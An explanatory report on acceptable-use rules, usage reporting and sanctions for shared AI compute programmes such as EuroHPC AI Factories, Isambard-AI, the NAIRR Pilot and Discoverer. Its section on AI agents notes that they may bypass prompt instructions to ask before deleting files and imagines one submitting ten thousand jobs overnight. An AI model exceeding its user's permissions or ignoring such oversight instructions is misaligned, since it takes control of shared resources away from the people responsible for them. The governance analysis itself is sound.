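# Acceptable-use rules, usage reporting and sanctions for shared AI compute

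## What shared AI compute is and how it can be used for the wrong purpose

Shared AI compute is a pool of processors that one organisation operates and many separate users share to train or run AI models. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit neural networks because they do many calculations at once. The organisation that runs the machines and grants access, called the compute provider, is a supercomputing centre, a university or a cloud company. Users don't own the hardware but get time on it, which providers count in GPU-hours (one GPU reserved for one hour) or node-hours (one whole server reserved for one hour).

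Outside the commercial cloud, a provider of shared AI compute approves a project, such as building a model that predicts protein structures, and grants it an allocation, which is a fixed amount of machine time for that purpose and for a set period. The hardware doesn't restrict how the time is used, so the same GPUs can train a chatbot for a start-up or sit idle. Non-intended use means any use other than the one for which the provider gave access, whether harmful, self-interested or merely wasteful. Misuse is narrower and covers only conduct that the provider's own rules define as a breach.

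### Who provides it

The European Union provides public AI compute mainly through AI Factories, which combine supercomputers adapted to AI with advice and training for users. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that funds and coordinates the machines with participating countries, lets researchers, public authorities and firms use them free of charge. According to its *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), it was setting up 19 AI Factories in July 2026. Some were still only planned, and neither of Poland's two sites was running when the think tank Interface published *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) that month.

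Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives academics, companies and other organisations time on the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips. Zenith replaced an older machine, Dawn, in October 2026, according to the research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) on its page *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

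The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which brokers access to resources that federal agencies and companies supply. Microsoft, for example, committed $20 million in credits on its Azure cloud. The people who approve a project can therefore work for a different organisation from the people who run its jobs. When NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations center, Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

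Universities run smaller machines for their own staff. Stanford's Marlowe has 248 Nvidia H100 GPUs for more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford University's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*. Commercial clouds sell time to customers, who pay instead of going through a project review. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers reserve GPUs for a future date through *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Customers pay up front, at rates that AWS revises with supply and demand, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

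### From application to last job

Applicants to a public or university provider first make a written case for access. Stanford University's *Project application guide* asks for a two-to-four-page statement of the computing the project needs, including the code, the length of a typical job, the number of GPUs it uses and why an ordinary laboratory machine or a cloud would not be enough. Staff then judge the team's experience, software, readiness and need for Marlowe, the university's GPU cluster. These criteria concern whether the team can use the cluster well, and would not expose an applicant who describes one project and plans another.

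How closely reviewers examine an application depends mostly on how much computing time it requests. ACCESS, which allocates time on many US research machines, states in its *Allocations Policies* that scrutiny rises with the scale of the request. Other programmes follow the same pattern. Firms new to the AI Factories can start with the short form described in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), and slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) describe a similar shortcut for American researchers. Applicants for the biggest British awards review one another's proposals under the government's *AI open access call* (2026). Stanford University's entry tier requires only a form from a faculty member, according to *Apply for access to Marlowe*.

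| Route | Time on offer | Check before access | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories, Playground (EuroHPC JU) | Small allocation for one to three months | Eligibility and technical fit, first come, first served | Two working days |
| Marlowe, Basic Access (Stanford University) | 5,000 free GPU-hours for a new group | Form from a faculty member | A few business days |
| NAIRR Pilot, Start-Up (NAIRR Pilot) | Capped amount | Short project description | Within two weeks |
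| AIRR, Gateway (UKRI) | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | Light-touch staff review, then a partly random award | About one month |
| AIRR, Open Access (*AI open access call*) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Review by fellow applicants, then a partly random award | At least five weeks after the deadline |

A successful applicant becomes the project's principal investigator (PI), who is responsible to the provider for the project and everyone working on it. At UKRI, the project lead receives an offer letter with the terms and accepts them by logging in and using the machine. The PI then adds colleagues and students. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes the PI responsible for vetting each person, confirming that each account belongs to the right person, and removing people who no longer have a role.

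From then on, users run their work as jobs. For each job, a user writes a short script that specifies the program, the number of GPUs and the maximum running time, and sends it to the scheduler. This software queues jobs, assigns them to machines and records who used what. Marlowe and many other clusters use a scheduler called Slurm. Each job uses up part of the allocation, which ends when the hours or the months run out. Some providers also want a report on the results. Under EuroHPC JU's conditions, for example, AI Factories users commit to submitting one when their allocation ends.

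### Why cheap time invites other uses

From September 2026 Stanford University charged groups with approved projects $0.30 per GPU-hour on Marlowe, a rate it sets below market value. Public programmes in Europe charge nothing. In July 2026 AWS raised its price for an H200, which is similar to Marlowe's H100 but has more memory, to $5.97 per hour, the Miami Herald reported. That is about twenty times Stanford's rate. At the AWS price, a 10,000-hour Gateway award would cost roughly $60,000, and the largest Open Access award more than $8 million. Because the chips differ and a reseller would have to undercut AWS, these figures are upper limits on what a dishonest user could earn by reselling the time. The limits rise with market prices, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rental prices in 2026.

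Let *v* be what one more GPU-hour is worth to a user, *p* the price the user pays, and *c* the full cost of the hour, which is the electricity plus the value of the work the next person in the queue could have done. The user runs the job whenever *v* > *p*, but the hour is well spent only if *v* > *c*. On a commercial cloud, *p* is close to *c*, so a customer who wastes an hour mostly wastes their own money. Where *p* is zero, users will run any job with the slightest value to them, while the funder pays for the electricity and others in the queue wait.

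Misuse of a shared cluster can cause long delays for other users. For *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. Stanford University scheduled one team to hold up to 192 of the 248 GPUs on its Marlowe cluster for a week in September 2026. That run had approval, but it gives a sense of how much other work one user can displace.

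A fixed allocation restrains people somewhat, because time spent on a side project is no longer available for the main one. The restraint weakens when applicants ask for more than they need, and it disappears near the deadline. UKRI's Gateway hours expire after three months, so any left in the last week are of no use to the approved project but may still be useful to its members. UKRI will also add 50% to an award once a project has used over 90% of its hours for any purpose, if enough time remains.

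### Five kinds of non-intended use

**Work outside the approved project** is often respectable research, such as a student's second paper or a favour to a colleague whose own application failed. It harms the applicants whom reviewers turned down and the users further back in the queue. The provider can see very little of it, because a scheduler records the account, the number of GPUs and the duration, and one training run looks much like another on those measures. Stanford's applicants do state their typical and largest jobs in advance, so staff can compare these with what a group actually runs. They can spot a group that described single-GPU jobs and starts filling whole servers, but not one whose unapproved jobs resemble its approved ones.

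**Private gain** takes two main forms, cryptocurrency mining and resale of compute time. A miner keeps the coins while the provider pays for the power. Mining is comparatively easy to recognise, since the program repeats one known calculation for as long as it runs and usually exchanges data with an outside network. Resale harms the same people and adds a security risk, because it lets strangers onto the machine. It shows up more in logins than in jobs, because the buyer needs access. Stanford University's *Marlowe Usage Violations* bars both shared credentials and any tool that lets a person bypass Marlowe's login. A PI who sells time needs neither, because the PI can add the buyer as a project member and is also the person responsible for vetting new members.

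**Commercial work on research-only time** is hard to define because most public providers also welcome firms. The breach is using an access route meant for other work. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) admits companies that take part in EU-funded research and sends all others to the industrial routes. In Britain, a firm must contribute its own money, because UKRI lets free compute cover at most 70% of the costs of a small company's feasibility study and 25% of those of a large company's experimental development of a product or process. A professor who trains a start-up's product on an academic award avoids that contribution, at the expense of the funder and of rivals who paid it. Usage records are unlikely to reveal this, since the same code and data can serve a journal article or a product. Evidence emerges, if at all, when the company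 launches something.

**Forbidden purposes**, such as weapons development, differ from other misuse because the people harmed may never have used the computer. The lost GPU-hours hardly matter by comparison. Providers also forbid different things. UKRI lists defence among the sectors from which it particularly wants Gateway applications, and Interface interviewed a Polish defence start-up as a prospective user of the AI Factories. Work that one provider invites could therefore be a breach at another. To recognise a forbidden purpose, a provider has to know what a model is for, which it cannot learn from processor load or power use. Reviewing projects more strictly as they use more GPU-hours is also unreliable, because a dangerous project can be small.

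**Waste** is the most visible of the five and the only one with good measurements, though these come from general research computing. On the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, chemistry and chemical engineering took about 61% of the reserved time. The cluster's GPUs ran at 29% of their computing capacity while users queued for hours or days. Jobs that never used their GPUs took 2.82% of the reserved time, and three quarters of that loss came from idle jobs that ran for more than eight hours. Only about 45 of the 7,399 jobs (0.6%) were in this group, so a provider could find them in an afternoon.

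Partial use is a larger loss and is easier to miss. Half of the single-GPU jobs kept, on average, less than 5% of the chip's computing units busy. Sheinberg and colleagues showed that the standard Nvidia reading can hide this, because a program that occupies one of 108 units may register as 100% utilisation. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) puts average use at typically below 30% in academic settings where every researcher has a separate machine and no scheduler reclaims idle time, although this figure is an expectation, not a measurement.

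Most of this waste can happen without bad faith, because users guess running times badly and most clusters assign whole GPUs even to programs that need a fraction of one. It can still be misuse, though. Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy* tells users to request only the processors and memory their jobs need, because unused GPUs make everyone wait longer. Staff may end the jobs and suspend the accounts of people who ignore the policy's rules.

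### The tools, in the order a project meets them

The provider first reviews the user's application. The equivalent in a commercial cloud is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is and sometimes what the service is for. Before running a first job, the user accepts an acceptable-use policy (AUP), which states the permitted and forbidden uses. While jobs run, the provider's systems collect usage records, such as duration, processors used and power drawn. Some of these records can be used to disclose the project's energy use and carbon emissions. At the end, the user submits an outcome report explaining what the allocation was used for and what it produced. If the provider confirms a breach at any stage, it can apply graduated sanctions, from a warning to permanent exclusion. It can also keep a misuse record, a lasting note that counts against the person's next application.

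Some measures block a use and others only deter it. Marlowe has both kinds. Its password and two-factor check keep outsiders off the machine. Stanford University also threatens to cut off access for the user and the whole project in cases of abuse, but this works only on people who think they might be caught and who want to keep their access. A cap on GPU-hours is also a block, but it limits how much a project can run, not what it runs. A provider has few technical barriers against a member with a valid account, spare hours and an undeclared purpose, so it must rely mainly on deterrence. Putting the whole project at risk at least gives colleagues a reason to object, and they can often see what a job is for when the provider cannot.

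## Acceptable-use rules: what they forbid and whom they bind

Most providers define misuse in an acceptable-use policy (AUP). A recent and detailed example is *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026), written on behalf of PetaSC, the consortium that runs the Discoverer supercomputer in Sofia. Discoverer serves both EuroHPC JU projects and paying companies.

### The scope rule and the bans

PetaSC's central rule is that the jobs a team runs and the data it stores must match its approved proposal or contract. Any material departure needs written approval first. The rule also covers uses that no clause mentions, so a group with an award for modelling proteins may not train a chatbot with its leftover hours, even if the chatbot is harmless.

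The rule forbids more when the applicant's proposal is specific. A team that proposed "machine learning for biology" can run almost any biological model, while a team that named one model and one dataset may need permission to switch. PetaSC doesn't define a material change, so its staff must decide whether a new protein family counts as one. Some looseness is unavoidable because each experiment depends on the result of the last, but it favors applicants who describe their work vaguely.

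PetaSC also specifically bans users from mining cryptocurrency or earning similar revenue outside the terms of their award, reselling access, using the machine for recreation, and storing datasets and software unrelated to the project. The scope rule already covers nearly all of this, so the list mainly helps prevent arguments. For example, it makes it harder for a user to claim that mining coins to test the hardware is part of the project.

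Providers have to update their lists as new abuses appear. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which runs large research machines in Austin, added cryptocurrency to its rules in April 2018, according to the revision history of its *TACC Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Providers also differ on cryptocurrency mining. NAISS's *General terms of use* (2026), which apply to Sweden's national academic supercomputers, ban mining and mention no exception for research. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers Isambard-AI, allows mining for research if the centre's director approves.

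PetaSC's military ban goes further than the scope rule because it restricts how a team may use its results as well as what it may run. The ban covers weapons, military systems and dual-use applications (those with civilian and military uses) when the intended end use is military. Users may only apply project results to military purposes if the law authorises it and PetaSC gives written authorisation, which it doesn't expect to do for standard access. For example, a team may use a model that recognises vehicles in satellite images to plan traffic but not to choose military targets, even though the training run could be identical.

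PetaSC's definition of misuse also includes significant under-use of an allocation without justification, which keeps teams from hoarding time that others need. The scope rule bars a team that finishes early from spending its spare hours on another project, yet the team may have to explain why it left them unused. The safe course is to ask PetaSC in writing to approve new work.

### Who answers for a breach

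PetaSC applies its policy to anyone who uses Discoverer credentials, including people who never signed it. It also makes the PI responsible for the team's conduct and for keeping the member list accurate. This is sensible because a PI usually knows what each student is working on and can stop a side project by talking to the student. NAISS more explicitly requires the PI to ensure that the project uses its services only for the purpose granted. TACC requires PIs to train people on its procedures before adding them to a project. At ACCESS, PIs must also make sure that no member is subject to a research security prohibition from NSF or another federal agency.

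But a PI with thirty members can't follow every job, and the duty doesn't help when the PI is the one misusing the time. British terms therefore also bind the employer. Under Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms*, a user who clicks to accept enters a contract with the University of Bristol on behalf of their institution. The institution becomes liable for all activity under its accounts and must cover Bristol's costs if an outsider sues over that activity. Bristol caps its own liability at £1,000 in most cases.

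The contract gives Bristol a counterparty, the user's institution, that has money and can discipline its own staff. Its weak point is that individual users accept the terms by clicking on a login page. They warrant (give a legally binding assurance) that they have authority to commit their institution, but a junior researcher is unlikely to have authority to promise such compensation. The institution may not even know that the terms exist, in which case it cannot make its staff follow them.

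Bristol's background checks on institutions and projects also rely on the institution's warranty that its answers are accurate. The institution may exchange data only with locations that it named in the assessment and that Bristol or UKRI approved. A false answer is itself a breach, so if a team concealed a foreign partner, Bristol could act without proving that the partner had done anything harmful.

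Some providers bind the person and the institution separately. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which serves researchers funded by the US Department of Energy, requires every user to accept its policy. For certain projects, NERSC's *Institutional User Agreements* add a contract with the user's employer that covers matters such as intellectual property. Britain's AIRR programme was stricter with individuals when it offered small firms up to £400,000 each in commercial cloud credits. *Cloud access call* (2026) required each user to acknowledge the system's operating procedures and warned that a breach could lead to civil and criminal liability, including imprisonment.

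The many documents in force can conflict. PetaSC ranks its own from highest to lowest: the project contract, the AUP, the technical use policy, the online documentation and any other operational guidelines, all subject to mandatory law. A contract can therefore loosen a ban in the AUP, but a help page can't. The ranking doesn't list the Access Policy by name, although Kolev refers readers to it for publication deadlines and the limits on commercial work. A company in a dispute over those limits couldn't be sure which document prevails.

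### Isambard-AI's commercial ban and the companies invited to use it

Isambard-AI's written terms differ considerably from its provider's practice. The Access Terms, as they stood in April 2026, require users to share useful results with the public and forbid research "for private or commercial consumption or gain". Another clause bans all commercial use. The wording comes from the government grant that funds the machine. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1* reproduces the grant conditions, which list "No commercial use" as a fundamental assumption. According to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, the grant began in October 2023 to support AI safety work and research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies, a list that does not include companies.

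Yet companies now have their own routes to the machine. UKRI reserves its Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized British businesses that are developing AI products "prior to market launch". Each project can have 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, and UKRI wants the route to help firms respond quickly to market opportunities. UKRI updated these terms on 15 October 2026. *Offer Beyond Investment*, from the government's Sovereign AI fund, advertised up to one million GPU-hours per start-up in a round that has since closed, and listed dual-use systems among its priorities. In the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, the machine's operator said it was proud to provide the computing.

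A narrow definition of commercial use would remove part of the contradiction. If the phrase means only selling a finished product or running a paid service on Isambard-AI, a start-up training a prototype is still doing research. The subsidy caps that UKRI (2025) applies to company projects support this reading, because they treat the free computing time as partial support for research and development. But the narrow reading doesn't fit the clause on private gain, because start-ups develop products to make money from them.

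The conditions in UKRI's offer letters might override the ban for these firms, but the Access Terms have no ranking like PetaSC's to show which conditions take precedence. The Access Terms let Bristol agree in writing to projects without a UKRI grant, but they include no similar exception to the commercial ban. Bristol may also have revised the terms. By August 2026 the site menu on Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *End User License Terms* listed only two schedules, on data processing and software licences, and no longer listed the grant conditions.

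Bristol is unlikely to expel a start-up that the government invited. The loose wording matters more for someone like the professor who trains a company's product on an academic award. That professor could point to the start-ups on the same machine and argue that Bristol doesn't enforce the ban. Bristol could answer that argument by making the rule depend on how users got access, as PetaSC does. PetaSC requires non-commercial users to publish their results and use them for non-profit purposes. Paying customers may keep their results confidential but must certify that their work is civilian. Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI (P1) instead sets different rules for different machines. P1's *Terms and Conditions* generally forbid commercial use on two clusters, but some commercial research may be allowed on a third, Gefion, case by case.

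### American research machines and a company cluster

The American programmes put more weight on openness. ACCESS limits its allocations to education, training and open research intended for publication, and requires work to fit the goals in the approved request. It also bans use for financial gain. NERSC doesn't permit proprietary results or data, which is stricter than a ban on profit because it also excludes a charity that wants to keep its model private. It also bars personal or private benefit and any military or defence end use. ACCESS's acceptable-use policy has no separate military ban, although classified work could hardly meet its publication requirement.

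Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, wrote a policy for employees and outside researchers who share its computing cluster. The policy's stated aim is to protect the company's systems and confidential information. It defines a project as research that an outside organisation carries out for the company with the approval of Stability AI's Compute Grant Committee. The company does not claim that the policy covers every situation, and it asks users to apply common sense or email the IT department when in doubt.

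| Provider | Who is bound | Work permitted | Private or commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverer, per Kolev | Anyone using its credentials; PI responsible for the team | Work within the approved proposal or contract | Civilian work under a paid contract |
| Isambard-AI, per Bristol Centre for Supercomputing | The user's institution | The described project, normally under a UKRI grant | Banned in the terms, though UKRI admits companies |
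| ACCESS | Each user; PI responsible for members | Open research and education within the approved request | Banned |
| NERSC | Each user, and for some projects the institution | Open research that the Department of Energy or NERSC's director authorises | Banned, along with proprietary results |
| Stability AI | Employees and outside researchers | Research for the company that its committee approves | The research is for the company |

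### Rules written for AI

Most of these rules are general enough to suit a computer that runs only weather models. The clauses that concern AI directly cover AI law, export control and software agents.

Providers mostly make users responsible for complying with AI law. Kolev requires suitable risk management and documentation wherever the EU AI Act applies to a workload. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing requires compliance with the EU Act and any British AI legislation, offers to supply information about the machine, and refuses liability if the user fails to comply. These clauses probably have little effect while a model is being trained, because Article 2 of the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research and most development work before a product goes on the market. The heavier duties begin when a company releases the model, which may no longer be on the provider's machine by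 then.

Export-control law restricts transferring sensitive goods, software and know-how to other countries or to certain people, and it affects shared machines because users can log in from abroad. Kolev requires users to identify controlled software and data before uploading them, and PetaSC may refuse or remove them. The Bristol terms go further by making the institution responsible for everyone who receives access and for the project's output as well, which would include a trained model. NAISS forbids remote connections from countries under export controls or sanctions, even through a server in an approved country.

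NERSC's policy on controlled material is unclear. NERSC first lists export-controlled code and data, personally identifiable information and protected health information among the things it does not allow, but later in the policy it requires prior written approval for storing or handling such material. A researcher with patient data could conclude either that the work is prohibited or that it needs written approval. NERSC last revised the policy in January 2019.

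AI agents raise a newer problem because they can act on a shared machine without waiting for the user. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is one of the strictest rules on them. It defines agentic AI as software that can carry out system actions for a user, such as running commands, deleting files or submitting jobs. It bans autonomous workflows, in which an agent keeps acting until it reaches a goal, without human approval of each step. The ban therefore covers an agent that edits training code, runs it, checks the score and tries again, even if it stays within the researcher's own allocation.

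The ban does not cover ordinary AI research. Arizona's researchers may train and fine-tune models, run chatbots on the cluster, and use coding assistants, provided that a person controls execution and job submission. The agent rules apply to a language model once it can execute commands or act independently on the system. Telling an agent in its prompt to ask before deleting anything doesn't count as human oversight, because the university thinks agents may bypass such instructions. According to the policy, another reason for caution is that agents behave unpredictably and staff may struggle to reconstruct an incident afterwards.

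Arizona treats anything an agent does through a researcher's account as the researcher's own action. Other computing centres do the same, even where they allow more. RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue University's research computing centre, holds users accountable for an agent's actions "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". Harvard's research computing service, FASRC, makes account holders responsible for monitoring their agents and for any costs the agents run up. NERSC permits coding agents under a user's direction and holds the user responsible for every command and all resource use.

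This settles who must answer for an agent, but not how much blame that person deserves. Rules elsewhere often depend on intent. The *Inappropriate Use Policy* of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) defines inappropriate use as a knowing violation that disregards earlier warnings. PetaSC forbids users from degrading the service, including with runaway batches of jobs, but only if they do so deliberately. If an agent submits ten thousand jobs overnight while its user is asleep, the user counts as having submitted them under Arizona's rule, but might not have committed a breach under a rule that requires knowledge or intent, at least the first time.

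Arizona's ban is also hard to apply fairly. The policy covers only tools that use AI, but researchers have long written ordinary scripts that read one job's result and submit the next, and the two can look alike in the job queue. Staff may stop activity that is consistent with an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended, so they will probably stop some harmless scripts too. Users whose agents work well also have a strong incentive not to disclose them.

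NAISS gives users a way to declare their agents. It allows automated access where the allocation and the machine explicitly permit it, as long as an identifiable user takes responsibility and the agent stays within the project's limits. Concealing the automation is itself a breach. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches, and practice remains unsettled. Clapham (2026), in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, a post to a mailing list for people who run computing clusters, described colleagues as split between refusing agents, going ahead "with hope as a strategy", and separating agents completely.

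Policies that predate the debate over AI agents don't clearly cover them. ACCESS forbids letting "automated processes not initiated by you" use a personal account. An agent that the user starts seems acceptable, but if that agent launches a second one, it's unclear who initiated the second. PetaSC forbids users from delegating their login to another person, but this rule may not cover AI agents.

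### Where the rules fail

Nearly all the rules depend on purpose, which providers know mainly from what users tell them. Kolev states that PetaSC does not routinely inspect the content of users' datasets, so a dishonest team can run an unapproved model under an approved project's name with little risk that anyone will open the files. Bristol's warranty and PetaSC's ban on misrepresenting a project's purpose take effect only after someone discovers the lie. Asking again during the project helps a little. P1 emails its users once or twice a year for a short explanation of their current research, and a governance board can review the accounts by hand. This should catch forgotten accounts and projects that have drifted, but a user who lied in the application can lie again in the reply.

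Trained models are a harder case, because they outlast the user's access to the machine. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file that the user can copy elsewhere. PetaSC expects users to take their data away within 30 days of a project's end. Its policy applies until PetaSC has revoked all credentials and the retention periods for stored data have ended. Only a few provisions continue after that, and Kolev names confidentiality, misuse records and publication credits. The ban on military use of results is not among them. A team could train a vehicle-recognition model for traffic planning, leave Discoverer, and sell the model to an army a year later. PetaSC might argue that the ban was meant to last, but the policy's text gives that argument weak support.

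Longer-lasting obligations would close only part of this gap. NAISS holds users liable after their accounts have ended, but only for damage and costs to NAISS itself. Public providers generally want results published, and once a team publishes its model weights, anyone can download them, including people who never accepted the provider's terms. Funders therefore have to trade openness against control over later use. Providers worried about a model's eventual use can best act before granting access, when they can still decline the project.

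Broad wording causes a different problem by leaving researchers unsure what is allowed. The Bristol terms forbid "illegal or immoral purposes" and give examples that range from fraud and terrorism to pornography, violence and cruelty. A team training a filter to detect violent videos needs such videos as data, but can't tell from this clause whether using them is acceptable. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing handles some such cases better in its separate AUP, which lets researchers obtain written permission for obscene material or ethics approval to study extremist content. Some general language is useful because no provider can list every harmful use in advance. But "immoral" leaves the decision to whoever reads the complaint, and cautious researchers may drop legitimate work that a less careful team would run.

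Many users probably never read the rules. No study appears to have measured this on shared research machines, but providers do little to make the rules easy to read. Isambard-AI users must comply with the Access Terms and their schedules, the centre's AUP, and several policies of Jisc, which runs Britain's academic network. PetaSC treats users who receive credentials as having confirmed that they read both its AUP and its technical policy. That may help in a dispute, but it doesn't show that users know the rules.

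A provider needs a written rule to suspend someone on solid legal ground. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms and Policies*, Bristol records when each user accepts its terms, so that it can prove acceptance in a dispute, and asks again after every change. It can then suspend a user who seems to be breaking the terms, even if that user never read them. NERSC and TACC reserve the right to end access for any reason, but a list of bans is still useful because staff have to justify their decisions to PIs, employers and funders, which is much easier when they can point to a clause. PetaSC also lets users who face enforcement ask for an explanation or appeal.

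A rule can deter users only if they know what it forbids. The scope rule has an advantage over long lists, because the PI who wrote the proposal knows what the compute time was for. But a student who joins the project a year later may never have seen the proposal.

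## Reports on results: what users must tell the provider

The scope rule ties a team to its proposal, and the outcome report is often the only time the team must tell the provider what came of that proposal. EuroHPC JU (2024) included this duty in its call for AI and data-intensive applications, which served companies, public bodies and research organisations. It requires the PI to describe the results obtained on the machines and give "qualitative feedback on the use of the resources".

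### The reporting cycle

Under that call, the PI must file the report within three months after the allocation ends, through the same portal as the application. If no report arrives, EuroHPC JU may disqualify later proposals from any member of the research group. The call also requires the PI to have an employment contract that runs at least three months beyond the allocation. EuroHPC JU gives no reason for this rule, but it means the PI should still be in the job when the report is due.

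Users may lose access to the machine before the three months allowed for the report are over. On Vega, a EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, users have at most one month after their project ends to copy their data elsewhere, and they can't run jobs during that month, according to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*. A PI who starts writing the report in the tenth week after the project ends can't rerun an experiment there or retrieve a forgotten file.

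The newer EuroHPC documents keep the reporting duty, with some variation. EuroHPC JU (2025) repeats the three-month deadline for Regular Access, the route for large projects in any field, which had two more application rounds in 2026. For the AI Factories, EuroHPC JU leaves the details to each call. The duty also covers small awards such as Benchmark Access, which gives teams a little time to test how their code runs and has its own final-report form. Awards for AI in science now last six months, half the length of a 2024 award, so a team that wins several in a row will report more often.

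The NAIRR Pilot asks for shorter but more frequent reports. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a PI sends two or three paragraphs after one month, the same again after six months, and three pages on completion. Projects should finish within a year, so most teams report twice while they still have compute hours left. Columbia's summary mentions no penalty for failing to report.

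Discoverer's deadline is harder to determine. Kolev gives it as typically six months after a Regular Access allocation ends, but EuroHPC JU allows only three months for the same route. PetaSC's policy also requires PIs to meet "published deadlines", so the shorter limit presumably applies to awards made through EuroHPC JU. A PI who read only the local policy could submit the report three months late.

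The longer deadline has another drawback. PetaSC may delete its records of individual jobs six months after a project expires, and Kolev advises users to export their data before then if they need it for reporting. A report that arrives on the last permitted day could therefore reach staff just as they lose the records they need to check it. PetaSC could avoid this by keeping each project's records until someone has read and accepted its report.

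In Britain, the published reporting terms for Isambard-AI apply to the operator, not the users. Under the grant conditions reproduced by Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, the University of Bristol must give UKRI information on outputs and impacts during the grant and, on request, for seven years afterwards. UKRI may also ask for an end-of-award report within three months, and will not consider new applications from the grant holder while that report is overdue. But the conditions define the funded project as buying and running the machine, and expressly exclude the research that users do on it. A team training a model on Isambard-AI must submit a report only if its own award terms require one.

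Two ideas in these conditions would still suit a compute provider. The bar on new applications lasts only while the report is overdue, so a late grant holder always has a reason to finish it. By contrast, EuroHPC JU's call doesn't state how long a disqualification lasts or whether a late report would lift it. UKRI can also inspect the grant holder's financial records and visit the project team, which gives it evidence beyond the grant holder's own account.

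In Canada, operators of research platforms and portals, which are online services that many scientists share, can win up to three years on the national machines. They must report every year, and the funder won't extend the deadline. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RPP Annual Progress Report Guidelines*, a project that misses the deadline doesn't get its current allocation renewed.

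| Programme | When the report is due | What it contains | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU, 2024 AI call | Within three months of the allocation's end | Results and feedback, on a set form | Later proposals from the whole group may be disqualified |
| NAIRR Pilot, per Columbia University | After one month, after six months and on completion | Two short updates, then three pages | No penalty in the summary |
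| Discoverer, per Kolev | Typically within six months for Regular Access | Final report on a PetaSC or EuroHPC form | May affect later applications from the PI or group |
| UKRI grant for Isambard-AI, per Bristol Centre for Supercomputing | Within three months, if UKRI asks | Conduct and outcome of the grant to the operator | No new application from the grant holder while overdue |
| Canadian platforms and portals, per Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Every year | Outcomes and use of the machines | No renewal |

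It is less clear who reads these reports. Under EuroHPC JU's 2024 call, two independent experts score every proposal on three criteria, but the call describes no comparable scoring of final reports. HPC Vega also lists a progress report, which teams use when they apply to continue a project. Reports are probably read most closely then, because someone has to decide whether the team deserves more time. A team that doesn't plan to apply again has little reason to worry about either the review or the penalty.

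### Public lists of projects

Some programmes also tell the public who is using their machines and for what. The NAIRR Pilot stated in its first call that it would post each PI's name and affiliation with the project's title and abstract. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the list also showed the resources each project had received. EuroHPC JU's 2024 call goes further in one respect, because applicants allow EuroHPC JU to publish their final reports. EuroHPC JU may also name the PI and every team member from one year after the allocation ends, though the call does not oblige it to publish the reports or the names.

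A public list of awards lets people check them using knowledge that the provider's staff don't have. Suppose the list shows a professor with 50,000 GPU-hours for a climate model. Staff at the computing centre may not know whether the professor's group does climate research, but a rival in the field would, as would a former student or an applicant whose own climate project was turned down. The size of the award matters because a thin result would raise questions after 50,000 GPU-hours but not after a few hundred.

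Discoverer has an internal version of this. PetaSC doesn't anonymise usage, so anyone with an account on the cluster can see each project account's name, limit and usage. They are well placed to object, since they are waiting in the same queue. They can see that a protein project used a third of its hours in one week, but not what it ran.

Publicity only works if somebody reads what is published, and a vague abstract gives them little to compare. It can also harm honest users. An abstract posted at the start shows competitors what a group is planning. EuroHPC JU's one-year delay protects a team against that, but by then Discoverer, for example, may have deleted the job records that could settle a complaint. A company that expects its rivals to read its report will also write a less candid one. A provider that wants users to be frank about failures and changes of plan might do better to publish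 a short summary and keep the full report private. Nobody appears to have tested whether public listing changes what people run on shared AI compute.

### What a report can bring to light

An absence of results is the easiest thing to see in a report, but it is weak evidence of misuse, because experiments fail and many good projects still have no paper three months after their last job. UKRI's seven-year window suits publications much better, but if no paper appears, the provider finds out long after the hours were used, when the student who used them has probably left.

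Changed aims are easier to judge if the proposal was specific. Michael and Middelkoop, who advise NAIRR applicants, present a model request for 200 training runs in four named tasks. It totals 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip, with a share specified for each task. If the team's final report covered only the first task, which accounts for 10,000 of the GPU-hours, a reader could ask about the other 40,000. The same report would look complete if the proposal had been vaguer.

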